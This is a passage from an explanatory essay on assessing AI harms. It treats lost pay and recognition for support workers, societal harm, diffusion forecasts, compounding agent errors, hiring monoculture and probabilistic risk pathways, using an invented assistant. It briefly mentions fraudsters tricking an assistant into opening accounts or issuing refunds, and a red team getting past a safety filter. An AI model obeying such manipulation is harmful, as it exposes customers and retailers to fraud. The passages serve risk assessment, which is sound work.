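The repository's entry on the devaluation of human effort is mostly about creative work. Slattery and colleagues describe models that learn from artists' and writers' work, often without permission, and produce substitutes faster than any person could. Creators may earn less, people may appreciate human skill less, and culture may become more uniform. The entry has little on jobs like customer support. Workers may also face pressure to accept worse pay because AI could replace them, but the repository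 puts that harm under inequality and job quality. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), which discusses Microsoft's guidance on technology harms, lists "devaluation of individual expertise" alongside credit discrimination and economic exploitation.

An assessor who wants to cover the loss of individual value should therefore make separate entries for its economic, cultural and bargaining forms.

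The economic form of lost individual value is a fall in what a skill earns. Automation doesn't always cause this. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American office jobs that computers transformed. Between 1980 and 2018, typical pay for accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, adjusted for inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, typical pay for stock and inventory clerks fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

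Autor and Thompson explain this with a model in which each job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines can't. Some tasks require expertise, while almost anyone can do the others. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify for what remains, so pay falls and employment grows. This is roughly what happened to inventory clerks, who were left with more counting and stocking. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify. For example, accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and spent more time solving problems.

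To test the model, Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations. They used the words in each task's description to estimate how much expertise it requires, on the theory that rare words used mainly in one field indicate specialist knowledge. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling relative pay and rising employment, and those that lost inexpert tasks tended to have the reverse. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that higher productivity may also explain the decline in accounting clerks' jobs, by satisfying the demand for their work.

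This complicates the risk pathway for the invented assistant. If it answers the easy questions and leaves the tangled bills to people, support workers might end up like the accounting clerks, with fewer jobs but higher pay. A $10,000 fall in pay is more plausible if the assistant untangles the bills and people only apologise to the customer and read out the result. "Automation of support work" is too vague an entry, because an assessor can't infer from it whether pay is likely to rise or fall.

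Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,179 customer support agents, comparing the roughly 1,600 who received an AI assistant with the rest. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the assistant raised productivity, mainly among newer and less skilled agents, while the most skilled gained little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a survey of 191 low-performing agents, about 77% of whom agreed that AI suggestions made them faster. If a newcomer can nearly match a veteran, the employer has less reason to pay extra for experience, though neither result shows that anyone's pay fell.

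### Less recognition and less leverage

The cultural form of the loss of individual value is a loss of recognition. The philosopher Axel Honneth argues in *The Struggle for Recognition* that people's sense of their own worth depends partly on whether others value what they contribute. A salaried translator may lose this recognition without losing pay if her colleagues assume software did the work. Thompson told MIT Sloan that deep knowledge of local streets was once "a real differentiator" for taxi drivers. Passengers can now follow the route on a phone and complain about a wrong turn.

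Recognition is hard to measure, and it doesn't always fall. Factory-made crockery may have made people admire handmade pots more. An assessor could survey workers, managers and customers before release and again later. This costs less than most safety testing.

The bargaining form is a loss of leverage, and it can begin before a company automates anything. In an invented example, a support worker could earn $30,000 elsewhere, and her employer would pay up to $60,000 before deciding to manage without her. If they split the difference, she earns $45,000. Then the assistant comes on the market, and the most her employer would pay drops to $40,000. Splitting the difference now gives her $35,000. She has lost $10,000 a year, although she does the same work just as well and her employer hasn't bought the assistant.

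Slattery and colleagues say this pressure extends beyond wages to benefits and working conditions. A worker who knows she is replaceable may also stop asking for a safer chair or a Saturday off, and a count of jobs lost to AI would include none of these effects.

### Is this just ordinary competition?

Suppose a second bakery opens on a street and the first loses half its customers. The first owner is worse off, but most people wouldn't say her rival harmed her. John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose a fair contest have no right to be spared the disappointment, and that society should intervene only against fraud, treachery or force. Support workers who lose out to a cheaper AI assistant seem to be in the same position as the baker. The pay they lose also stays with employers and customers, who can spend it on other things.

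Which harms belong on the list depends partly on how harm is defined. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that the proposed EU AI Act referred to harm more than 29 times, but that a good definition has been hard to find. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Under this definition, a fall in pay is a harm only if it wrongs the worker.

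A risk assessment can use a broader definition, because its purpose isn't to assign blame. A flood harms a town without wronging anyone, and the Guide 51 definition doesn't mention wrongdoing. People deciding whether to release the assistant would want to know about a $4 billion loss even if nobody owed the workers compensation. But if every setback counts as a harm, the second bakery needs a harm list too, and so does almost every useful product. The assessor would have to set a minimum size for the harms listed, and record who gains as well as who loses.

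Some of the competition may also be unfair by Mill's standard. An illustrator who loses commissions to a model trained on her drawings without permission has a complaint the baker doesn't. Slattery and colleagues describe the law here as a grey area. Support workers might have a similar complaint if the vendor had secretly trained the assistant on recordings of their best calls.

The case for letting skills lose their value also depends on people being able to move to other work. History is somewhat encouraging. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor, Chin and colleagues, who find that new kinds of work create demand for scarce expertise and pay a premium for it. In the United States, building plants during the Second World War seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid jobs that needed more expertise. But a 58-year-old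 support worker may not have time to wait for a new occupation, and AI may learn the new work as quickly as she does. The assessor should therefore ask how fast the skill is losing value and what other work people could move to.

The comparison with the bakery is a good reason not to treat lost pay as proof that the vendor has done something wrong, but it doesn't justify leaving the loss off the list. The comparison is a stronger objection to the cultural form, since nobody has a right to be admired, but the assessor can still record that people expect to feel less valued.

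### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha, a legal scholar, also distinguishes harms by whose interests they set back. Her example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Discrimination against one person as a result is an individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of these harms to all the people of colour the system scans. The system also causes a societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Similarly, officials who rely on AI decisions they can't check can weaken the rule of law, even for people who never go to court.

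Laws that rely on individuals to complain tend to miss societal harm, and Smuha gives three reasons. People may not know that a system has affected them (the knowledge gap problem). Their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the practice for their own benefit, without caring how it affects others (the egocentrism problem). For example, a customer who accepts a chatbot because the queue is shorter is unlikely to think about support workers. Societal harm also tends to appear late, after many organisations have used similar systems many times, so it is hard to say who caused it.

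The boundary between collective and societal harm isn't very clear. Tan, who made this criticism in a 2023 post on a London School of Economics blog, suggests drawing society as a network, with people as dots and their relationships as lines. Individual and collective harms damage the dots, while societal harm damages the lines, sometimes between people whom AI hasn't directly harmed. For example, if recommender systems show younger and older people different political messages, the two groups may come to trust each other less. This test works well for polarisation but is less helpful for harm to courts or elections, unless a citizen's relationship with the state also counts as a line.

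For the hypothetical assistant, the workers' $4 billion loss is collective, because it is the sum of 400,000 individual losses of $10,000. There could also be a societal harm, which no individual worker's claim would include. If people see skilled workers lose a quarter of their pay in a year, they may decide that learning a skill isn't worth the trouble, and this would affect employers and students who have nothing to do with customer support.

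Smuha warned in 2021 that the proposed AI Act focused on individual harm and largely ignored the cumulative effects of widespread use. This gap seems to remain, since Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) finds in *Collective Societal Risks* that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society fall outside EU rules.

### A harm list for the invented assistant

The assessor can now go through the repository's 24 subdomains and ask who would bear each harm. Many entries would be familiar to any software company, such as leaked addresses or fraudsters who trick the assistant into opening someone's account. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues add a "biospheric" level to the individual and social ones, so the assessor would also include the electricity the assistant uses. The table focuses on bad advice and the harms an ordinary assessment is most likely to miss.

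| Harm | Who bears it | Level | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous wrong answers | 10 customers a month at launch, 4,000 a month a year later | Individual | Harmful conversations per 100,000 |
| Worse answers in a second language | Customers who aren't fluent | Collective | Harm rate by language |
| Unfair refusal of refunds, if a retailer lets the assistant decide | Honest customers it treats as suspicious | Individual | Results of matching claims from different neighbourhoods |
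| Lower pay | 400,000 support workers, who lose $10,000 a year each | Collective | Pay before and after launch, and which tasks the assistant takes over |
| Less recognition | Support workers, including those whose pay holds up | Collective | Surveys before and after launch |
| Less leverage | Workers who keep their jobs | Collective | Changes in benefits and conditions, and mentions of AI in pay talks |
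| A wider income gap | Society, with the direct losses falling on workers | Societal | Who receives the savings, and how much they earned before |
| Dependence on one supplier | Retailers and their customers | Collective, or societal if most shops depend on it | Market share and time needed to switch |
| Less reason to learn a skill | Students, employers and the wider public | Societal | Enrolment in training courses |

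Some of these entries overlap. Less leverage might explain the whole $10,000 fall in pay, so the assessor should count the $4 billion only once, in the row for pay. Employers' savings and customers' lower prices belong in a separate list of gains that names the groups receiving them, so that they don't cancel out the workers' loss.

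## Estimating how far and how fast a harm spreads

The invented assistant does harm in 1 conversation out of 100,000, which comes to 10 customers a month at launch and 4,000 a month a year later. An assessor who writes down a single exposure figure has to pick one month and ignore the rest. To add diffusion, the assessor instead forecasts the number of conversations in each month, adds up the forecasts and multiplies the total by the harm rate:

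expected harms = p × (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_M)

Here p is the chance that a conversation does harm, and N₁ to N_M are the numbers of conversations in months 1 to M. The forecast depends on how the assessor expects the product to grow.

### Exponential and S-shaped growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. If the assistant grows exponentially from 1 million to 400 million conversations a month over a year, its monthly volume multiplies by the same factor g twelve times, so g¹² = 400 and g is about 1.65. The volume therefore grows by about 65% a month and doubles about every 1.4 months.

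No product can keep growing this fast for long. At this rate, the assistant would handle 8 billion conversations a month six months later, or about one for every person alive. Adoption more often follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the product runs out of new customers. The economist Zvi Griliches used such curves in 1957 to describe how hybrid corn spread across American states. The states differed in when farmers started planting it, how fast they switched and how much of their land they eventually planted with it.

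The most common S-shaped curve is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which volume reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed. Volume, N, grows at a proportional rate of r × (1 − N/K). A product at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, while a product at half its ceiling grows half as fast. Early sales data are therefore a poor guide to the ceiling, and the assessor needs other evidence, such as the total number of support conversations people already have with companies.

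An S-shaped curve can greatly lower the estimate of harm in the second year while raising it for the first. Suppose the market for the assistant tops out at 500 million conversations a month. A logistic curve that passes through the same two points, 1 million at launch and 400 million a year later, reaches only 497 million after 18 months. But it has to climb faster in the early months, so the assistant would harm about 10,700 customers over the first year, compared with about 6,200 under steady growth.

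### What a late review costs

Under steady growth, the first year looks like this:

| Months after launch | Conversations | Customers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5.4 million | 54 |
| 4 to 6 | 24 million | 240 |
| 7 to 9 | 107 million | 1,070 |
| 10 to 12 | 480 million | 4,800 |

Suppose the vendor needs six months to find and correct whatever causes the dangerous answers. If the vendor starts at launch, the assistant harms about 290 customers in the meantime. If the vendor starts at the beginning of month 7, the assistant harms about 5,900, or 20 times as many, even though the fault, the harm rate and the review team are the same. A review that began in month 7 would have to finish in under six weeks to keep the number of victims down to 290.

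*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), an article for the OECD's AI policy site, warns that policymakers who wait for conclusive data may get it too late to prevent the harm. In the assistant's case, most of the first year's evidence and most of its damage come in the last three months.

These forecasts are very sensitive to the growth rate. If use of the assistant grew by 50% a month instead of 65%, it would handle about 130 million conversations a month after a year. At 80%, it would handle nearly 1.2 billion. An error in the harm rate distorts the forecast less, because doubling p only doubles the total. The assessor should probably give a low, a middle and a high forecast, and say which month's sales figures would rule one of them out. A company can also limit growth, for example by releasing the assistant to a few customers at a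 time.

### Cheaper AI reaches more people

A forecast also needs to explain why a product is growing. Price is one of the easier causes to measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

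At that rate, a job that costs $1 to automate this year will cost about 8 cents next year. An employer for whom automation is worth 20 cents will then have a good reason to automate the job, which they don't have now. Assessments therefore go out of date even when nobody changes the product, because a lower price attracts new customers and makes new uses worthwhile.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to under 5-fold a year two years later. New uses are therefore likely to multiply in the months when the assessor knows least about the system.

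The thirteen-fold figure is an average over a few tests, and the true rate depends heavily on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A company that uses an assistant also has to pay for failed attempts, connecting it to the billing system, and having somebody check the results, and those costs probably fall much more slowly. One reader commented under the article that part of the decline may come from AI companies selling at a loss, in which case prices could rise again.

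### Access, use and reorganised work

Published adoption figures can differ several-fold because they count different things. In the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 8.7% of firms reported using AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). A firm counts as a user whether it uses AI for one task or hundreds. Annual growth slowed from 63% to 42%, although the gain in percentage points rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.0. This roughly matches the lower half of an S-shaped curve, but three years of data can't show where adoption will level off.

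In a separate OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms, reported by Inc. Arabia, 61% used at least one application with AI in it. In the official statistics, the figures are 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The survey reached firms through online platforms, so it missed many that do little online.

In OECD countries, 36.8% of individuals used a generative AI tool at some point in 2025, according to OECD data summarised by ITIF (2026), a US think tank. The share was over 75% among students and 14% among people aged 55 to 75. Worldwide counts usually cover weekly users, people who open a product at least once a week. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of at least 700 million weekly users for the leading AI systems. By November, ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion. Bengio and colleagues also estimate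 that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such figures make change look faster than it is. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of a method from the development of products, their adoption, and their slow diffusion through the economy as organisations change how they work. Factory owners saw large gains from replacing steam engines with electric motors only decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers. A widely reported survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI's main economic effects to take decades as well.

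The data from 2025 and 2026 fit part of this argument. Access has spread very fast, since anyone with a phone and a connection can try a chatbot. Use has followed fairly quickly. The share of firms using AI more than doubled in two years, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use by individuals has more than doubled too, which weakens the objection that most people only dabble. There is much less evidence that firms have reorganised work around AI. In the OECD survey, 76% of the firms that used AI were "novices" with basic tools for isolated functions, even though the sample leaned towards digitally experienced firms. But this is one survey of smaller companies, and large companies, which employ a lot of people, may well be further along.

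Average AI use can also rise slowly while one group adopts it quickly. According to ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a note for a small-business forum, AI use rose from 7% to 17.5% of small firms between 2023 and 2025, and from 30.4% to 52.1% of large ones. The gap widened by 11 percentage points but narrowed in relative terms, because large firms were over four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023 and three times as likely in 2025. The percentage-point gap would probably matter more to a corner shop competing with a supermarket, since the number of customers it loses depends on how many rivals have the technology.

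Slow diffusion is more reassuring for some harms than for others. Bad battery advice can do harm as soon as people use the assistant. A support worker can lose bargaining power even earlier, once her employer has access to a credible substitute. But employers have to reorganise work before pay falls generally because they have split up the job and given the harder parts to software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion applies to this harm, so governments have some time to prepare for it.

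| Harm from the invented assistant | What has to spread first | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous wrong answers | Use | Conversations a month |
| Less leverage in pay talks | Access | Employers that could buy a comparable assistant |
| Lower pay because the job has changed | Reorganised work | Employers that have moved skilled tasks to AI |
| Dependence on one supplier | Use of the same product | The largest supplier's share of conversations |

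The comparison with electric motors also fails once a product is in place, because a software vendor can send a new version to all its customers at once, whereas nobody could replace every motor in the country overnight. If the vendor of the invented assistant released an update a year after launch that doubled the harm rate, the update would harm an extra 4,000 customers in its first month, without any institution having to reorganise. The slow curve describes the first adoption of a technology, so an assessor reviewing an update should start from the product's existing exposure.

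A forecast for one product shouldn't copy the growth curve of a whole technology. Firms' use of AI grew by about 52% a year between 2023 and 2025, while the hypothetical assistant grows by 65% a month. A single product can grow this fast partly by taking customers from its rivals. If those rivals gave equally bad advice, some of the assistant's 4,000 victims a month would have been harmed anyway, and the assessor should say so.

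### Small errors over many steps

Exposure can grow without a single new customer if each task gets longer. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading a file, writing some code or sending a payment. Let h be the chance that any one step does harm. The chance that a step is harmless is 1 − h, and if the steps are independent, the chance that all T of them are harmless is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one harmful step is therefore:

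1 − (1 − h)^T

An agent that does harm in 1 step out of 10,000 (h = 0.0001) has about a 10% chance of at least one harmful step over 1,000 steps, and about a 63% chance over 10,000. This agent would look very safe in a test of single steps, but a company that had it pay invoices all week would probably have an accident.

By the same formula, the per-step risk h must be about 1 in a million for the chance of harm over 10,000 steps to stay at 1%. If an agent's steps become ten times as reliable in a year but its tasks become ten times as long, the risk per task hardly changes. Developers who report only the error rate per step would then be reporting an improvement that doesn't make users' tasks noticeably safer.

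Real steps are seldom independent. An agent that misreads a supplier's name in step 12 may then pay the wrong account forty times. When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks go wrong for the same average error rate, but the failures are worse. Some errors are harmless if the agent notices them in time. A check that catches nine in ten harmful steps before they take effect would cut the 63% to about 10%. A payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recall, so the assessor should estimate h separately for irreversible steps.

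The number of agents also matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart mentions another estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. If a company goes from 10 agents to 100 and their tasks become five times as long, there are 50 times as many steps in which something could go wrong, even though the company's number of users might not change.

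### When everyone relies on the same model

Multiplying an error rate by exposure gives the expected number of harms, but not whether they all fall on the same people. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers make their mistakes independently, about a third of the applicants get no wrongful rejections and most of the others get one or two. The chance that all ten employers reject a particular applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If the employers all use the same model, all ten wrongly reject the same 100 applicants.

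Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields of identical plants that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, focusing mainly on employers. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they found that firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than they would if each used its own, less accurate method. Roughly speaking, a second firm that consults the same ranking learns nothing new about the people the first firm passed over.

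Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the applicants. They used the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker, and proposed a way to measure it:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

A homogenization value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. To see what raises this value, researchers trained sets of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. In some sets the models learned from the same records, and in others they learned from separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised homogenization but left error rates nearly the same, so an accuracy test would not have detected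 the difference.

The results were mixed for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many different products. In tests with photographs of faces, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Failures also overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that compares only group averages could therefore miss a person whom every system fails for reasons unrelated to race.

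Buying AI models from different suppliers may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, models from different suppliers could become more alike in their mistakes as they improve.

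Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. When 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants got no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. However, all the simulated firms had the same job description, and an applicant unsuited to that job should do badly at every firm. The 20% therefore reflects both correct and mistaken rejections.

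### Evidence from real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers who developed the homogenization measure, uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. It analyses about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company used 555 models for these positions, so many positions shared a model, and 42 models served more than one employer. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and the company reused their results for any further applications in that time.

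The models rejected 42% of applications on average. If their decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is also more than independent decisions would produce. That 4% is only about 20 of 522 people, so it is much less certain than the result for four applications, which covers over 35,000 people.

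Comparison with an earlier experiment makes the shared vendor a more likely explanation. In that experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that the share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the types of job, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared vendor.

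The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Those 15 extra applications could be a serious burden for someone with rent due, and no single employer would have any record of it.

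Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the people the models always turned down may have been poor at all those jobs. They also didn't see the employers' final decisions, though they think a person with no recommendation was very likely to be rejected.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) tried to separate shared judgement from shared prejudice. They showed ten language models from different companies a job advert and asked which of two invented candidates to interview. They tested each model after its initial training (the base version) and after its developer had trained it further to follow instructions and behave well (the post-trained version). Across 76 occupations, they varied the candidates' names and graduation dates to suggest different races, sexes and ages.

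At least nine of the ten base models rejected the same candidate in favour of the rival in 5.6% of cases, compared with 17.3% for the post-trained models. If each model chose by coin toss, this would happen in about 1% of cases. Most of the increase seems to have come from better judgement, since the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience. But they also became harsher on older candidates in eight of the ten model families. At least nine of the ten post-trained models rejected 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The study used short, artificial profiles and fairly small models, so these percentages may not carry over to real hiring. The pattern is still worrying, because a company that tested only its own model would see a modest preference for younger candidates without learning that its competitors' models shared it.

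### Does a shared model leave people without work?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the argument that a shared hiring algorithm leads to joblessness, and looks at which candidates get jobs. Suppose ten employers have one vacancy each and twelve people apply to all of them. If every employer uses the same ranking, they all make their first offer to the same person. She can accept only one, so the other nine employers move down the list, until ten people have jobs. Ten different rankings would also leave ten people with jobs, so total unemployment is the same. Under the shared ranking, applicants with several offers can choose the job they like best. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work in which monoculture is better for applicants on average for this reason.

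This is a good reply to anyone who estimates unemployment by multiplying a model's rejection rate by the size of the workforce. It works less well where employers use a fixed pass mark and leave posts empty, or where a screening tool removes people before anyone has counted the vacancies. It also addresses only the total number of people without jobs. Two of the twelve applicants have no job under either arrangement, but with a shared ranking they are likely to be the same two month after month, and long unemployment makes a person harder to hire. An assessor looking for distributional harm would want to know how often the same people are left without a job, as well as how many are each time.

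The same reasoning applies outside hiring. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two US Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, adapts a formula that banks use for loan losses. It calculates an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. The paper then considers a large group of agents that run on one foundation model. Adding more agents averages out their separate mistakes but not faults in the model they share, which matter for systemic risk. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves it to others to fit the theory to real data.

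An assessor can calculate the result twice, first as if errors were independent and then as if every decision-maker using the model made the same ones. The truth will usually lie in between, and a large difference between the two results is a reason to find out how many decision-makers use the model. For the invented assistant, the expected number of bad answers is the same either way, but the assumption matters for the refund decisions on its harm list. If a retailer lets the assistant judge claims and it wrongly treats an honest customer as a fraudster, she can switch to another shop only if that shop doesn't use the same assistant.

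## Estimating harms that have no track record

The forecast for dangerous battery advice starts from a harm rate that the vendor of the invented assistant can measure in test conversations. There is no such rate for the fall in support workers' pay, because nobody can release the assistant into a hundred labour markets, withhold it from a hundred others and count how often pay falls. An assessor who waits for payroll records will detect the fall only after workers have lost the money.

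Assessors commonly use two methods to estimate a harm that has no track record. They can break the harm into steps and estimate each one separately, as engineers do for nuclear reactors, or they can ask many specialists the same question and combine their answers.

### Breaking a disaster into steps

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for systems whose worst failures are too rare to count. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and lists nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and waste management among the industries that now use it.

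Suppose a reactor core overheats only if the main pump fails, the backup pump also fails, and the operators don't notice in time. The company that runs the reactor has never had a meltdown but has decades of records on pumps. If the chances of failure are 1 in 100 a year for the main pump, 1 in 50 for the backup and 1 in 20 for the operators, the chance of overheating is 1 in 100,000 a year. An engineer can then work out how much a third pump would lower that chance.

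Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this doesn't transfer easily to AI. A power grid consists of generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these. Developers also keep changing a model's behaviour through further training, and a model may fail in ways they never anticipated. Assessors using the adapted method therefore look roughly at many possible harms rather than examine a few precisely, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

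### Looking for hazards one aspect at a time

The assessor begins with four aspects of the system. Capabilities are what it can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as chemistry or human psychology. Affordances are the connections and permissions that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the parts of the world it could harm.

The assessor imagines each aspect at its highest plausible level, holding everything else fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. If the invented assistant became as good at handling disputed bills as the best human worker, employers might stop paying for that skill. If it could issue refunds of any size, a fraudster who found the right wording could empty a retailer's account. The assessor then looks at pairs of aspects, because an ability that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with the wrong permission.

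Wisakanto and colleagues also have assessors look for harms from both competence and incompetence. Dangerous battery advice comes from incompetence, since the assistant is failing at its job, while the support workers' fall in pay comes from competence, or "succeeding at something we don't want". They expect competence to cause the larger harms, but point out that ordinary accuracy tests are better at finding incompetence. Their approach covers the support workers better than the Indian framework *ASTRA*, which excludes labour market disruption.

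### A pathway from the assistant to lower pay

The next task is to draw a risk pathway for each important hazard. In the adapted method, a pathway has six elements. The table shows them for the example of the support workers' pay.

| Element | What it is | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The capability, knowledge or affordance where the pathway starts | The assistant can untangle a disputed bill |
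| Hazard close to the source | The first dangerous consequence of that aspect | Employers can buy a cheap substitute for the most skilled part of a support job |
| Intermediate steps | The stages between the system and the harm | Employers give disputed bills to the assistant, the remaining work needs less skill, and more people compete for it |
| Propagation operators | Mechanisms that spread, enlarge or change the harm between steps | Employers copy their competitors, and small pay cuts add up |
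| Hazard close to the harm | The last weakness through which the harm arrives | Support workers negotiate their pay with few other offers |
| Terminal aspect | The part of the world that suffers | Individuals' economic opportunities: 400,000 workers lose $10,000 a year each |

The propagation operators are the most unusual element, and they allow the pathway to include diffuse harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a medical system that makes slightly biased diagnoses. The small harms accumulate as the system sees more patients, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors adapt their practice to the technology. Eventually, a whole group of patients has worse health.

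An assessor can trace a pathway forwards, from the assistant's skill at handling disputed bills to what could follow, or backwards, from support workers earning $10,000 less to what could have caused it. Working backwards, she would find causes unrelated to this vendor, such as a rival's assistant, a recession or employers moving the work abroad. She would also find that the harm depends on the workers having no equally well-paid jobs to go to, a condition that is easy to miss when working forwards.

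*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that discussions of extinction and similar dangers are often vague. It describes each risk along several dimensions to find precautions that work against many risks, and models pathways to find interventions in one particular scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues also use pathways to find where to intervene, but they use them to estimate a probability as well.

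For the support workers, the pathway in the table may be more useful for finding interventions than for estimating how likely the fall in pay is. Possible interventions include leaving disputed bills to people, or helping workers get other offers before they negotiate. An employer or a government could consider these without any such estimate.

### From a pathway to a probability

To get a probability, the assessor estimates the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the results. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified formula for misuse, where the vertical bar means "given that":

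P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Pay can fall without anyone misusing the assistant, so the middle step becomes the employers' decision to reorganise work. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% chance that the assistant can do the skilled part of the job, a 60% chance that employers then reorganise around it, and a 50% chance that pay then falls by $10,000. Multiplying these invented estimates (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) gives a 15% chance that all three happen.

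The method records this result as a band. Its nine likelihood levels range from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. Its six severity levels range from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a single risk level between 0 and 9.

Almost any relevant evidence can support a step. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team, a group that deliberately attacks a system to find its weaknesses. If the team gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use this as partial evidence about real attackers after considering how the test differed from real use. The evidence on pay gets weaker along the pathway. The vendor can test the assistant on disputed bills this week. For the employers' decision, the assessor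 might use the OECD finding that most smaller firms with AI still use only basic tools. For the fall in pay, she may have little more than the history of accounting and inventory clerks.

The assessor also keeps a log of her assumptions, the quality of her evidence, possible biases, and how much the answer would change if an important assumption were wrong. Suppose she has assumed that no law will require a person to handle disputed bills. If such a law would reduce the chance of reorganisation from 60% to 10%, the total would drop from 15% to 2.5%. Readers who expect the law to pass can see which assumption they disagree with. I think this is the best part of the method, because readers can't check the reasoning of an assessor who only writes "unlikely".

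When several people assess a system, they first make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning wherever they differ widely. They can revise their estimates but don't have to agree. The team keeps the highest revised estimate to avoid understating the risk, so a larger team will tend to report a higher risk. If three assessors end up at 5%, 10% and 30%, the team records 30%, although the average is 15%, and a fourth assessor could only raise that figure or leave it unchanged.

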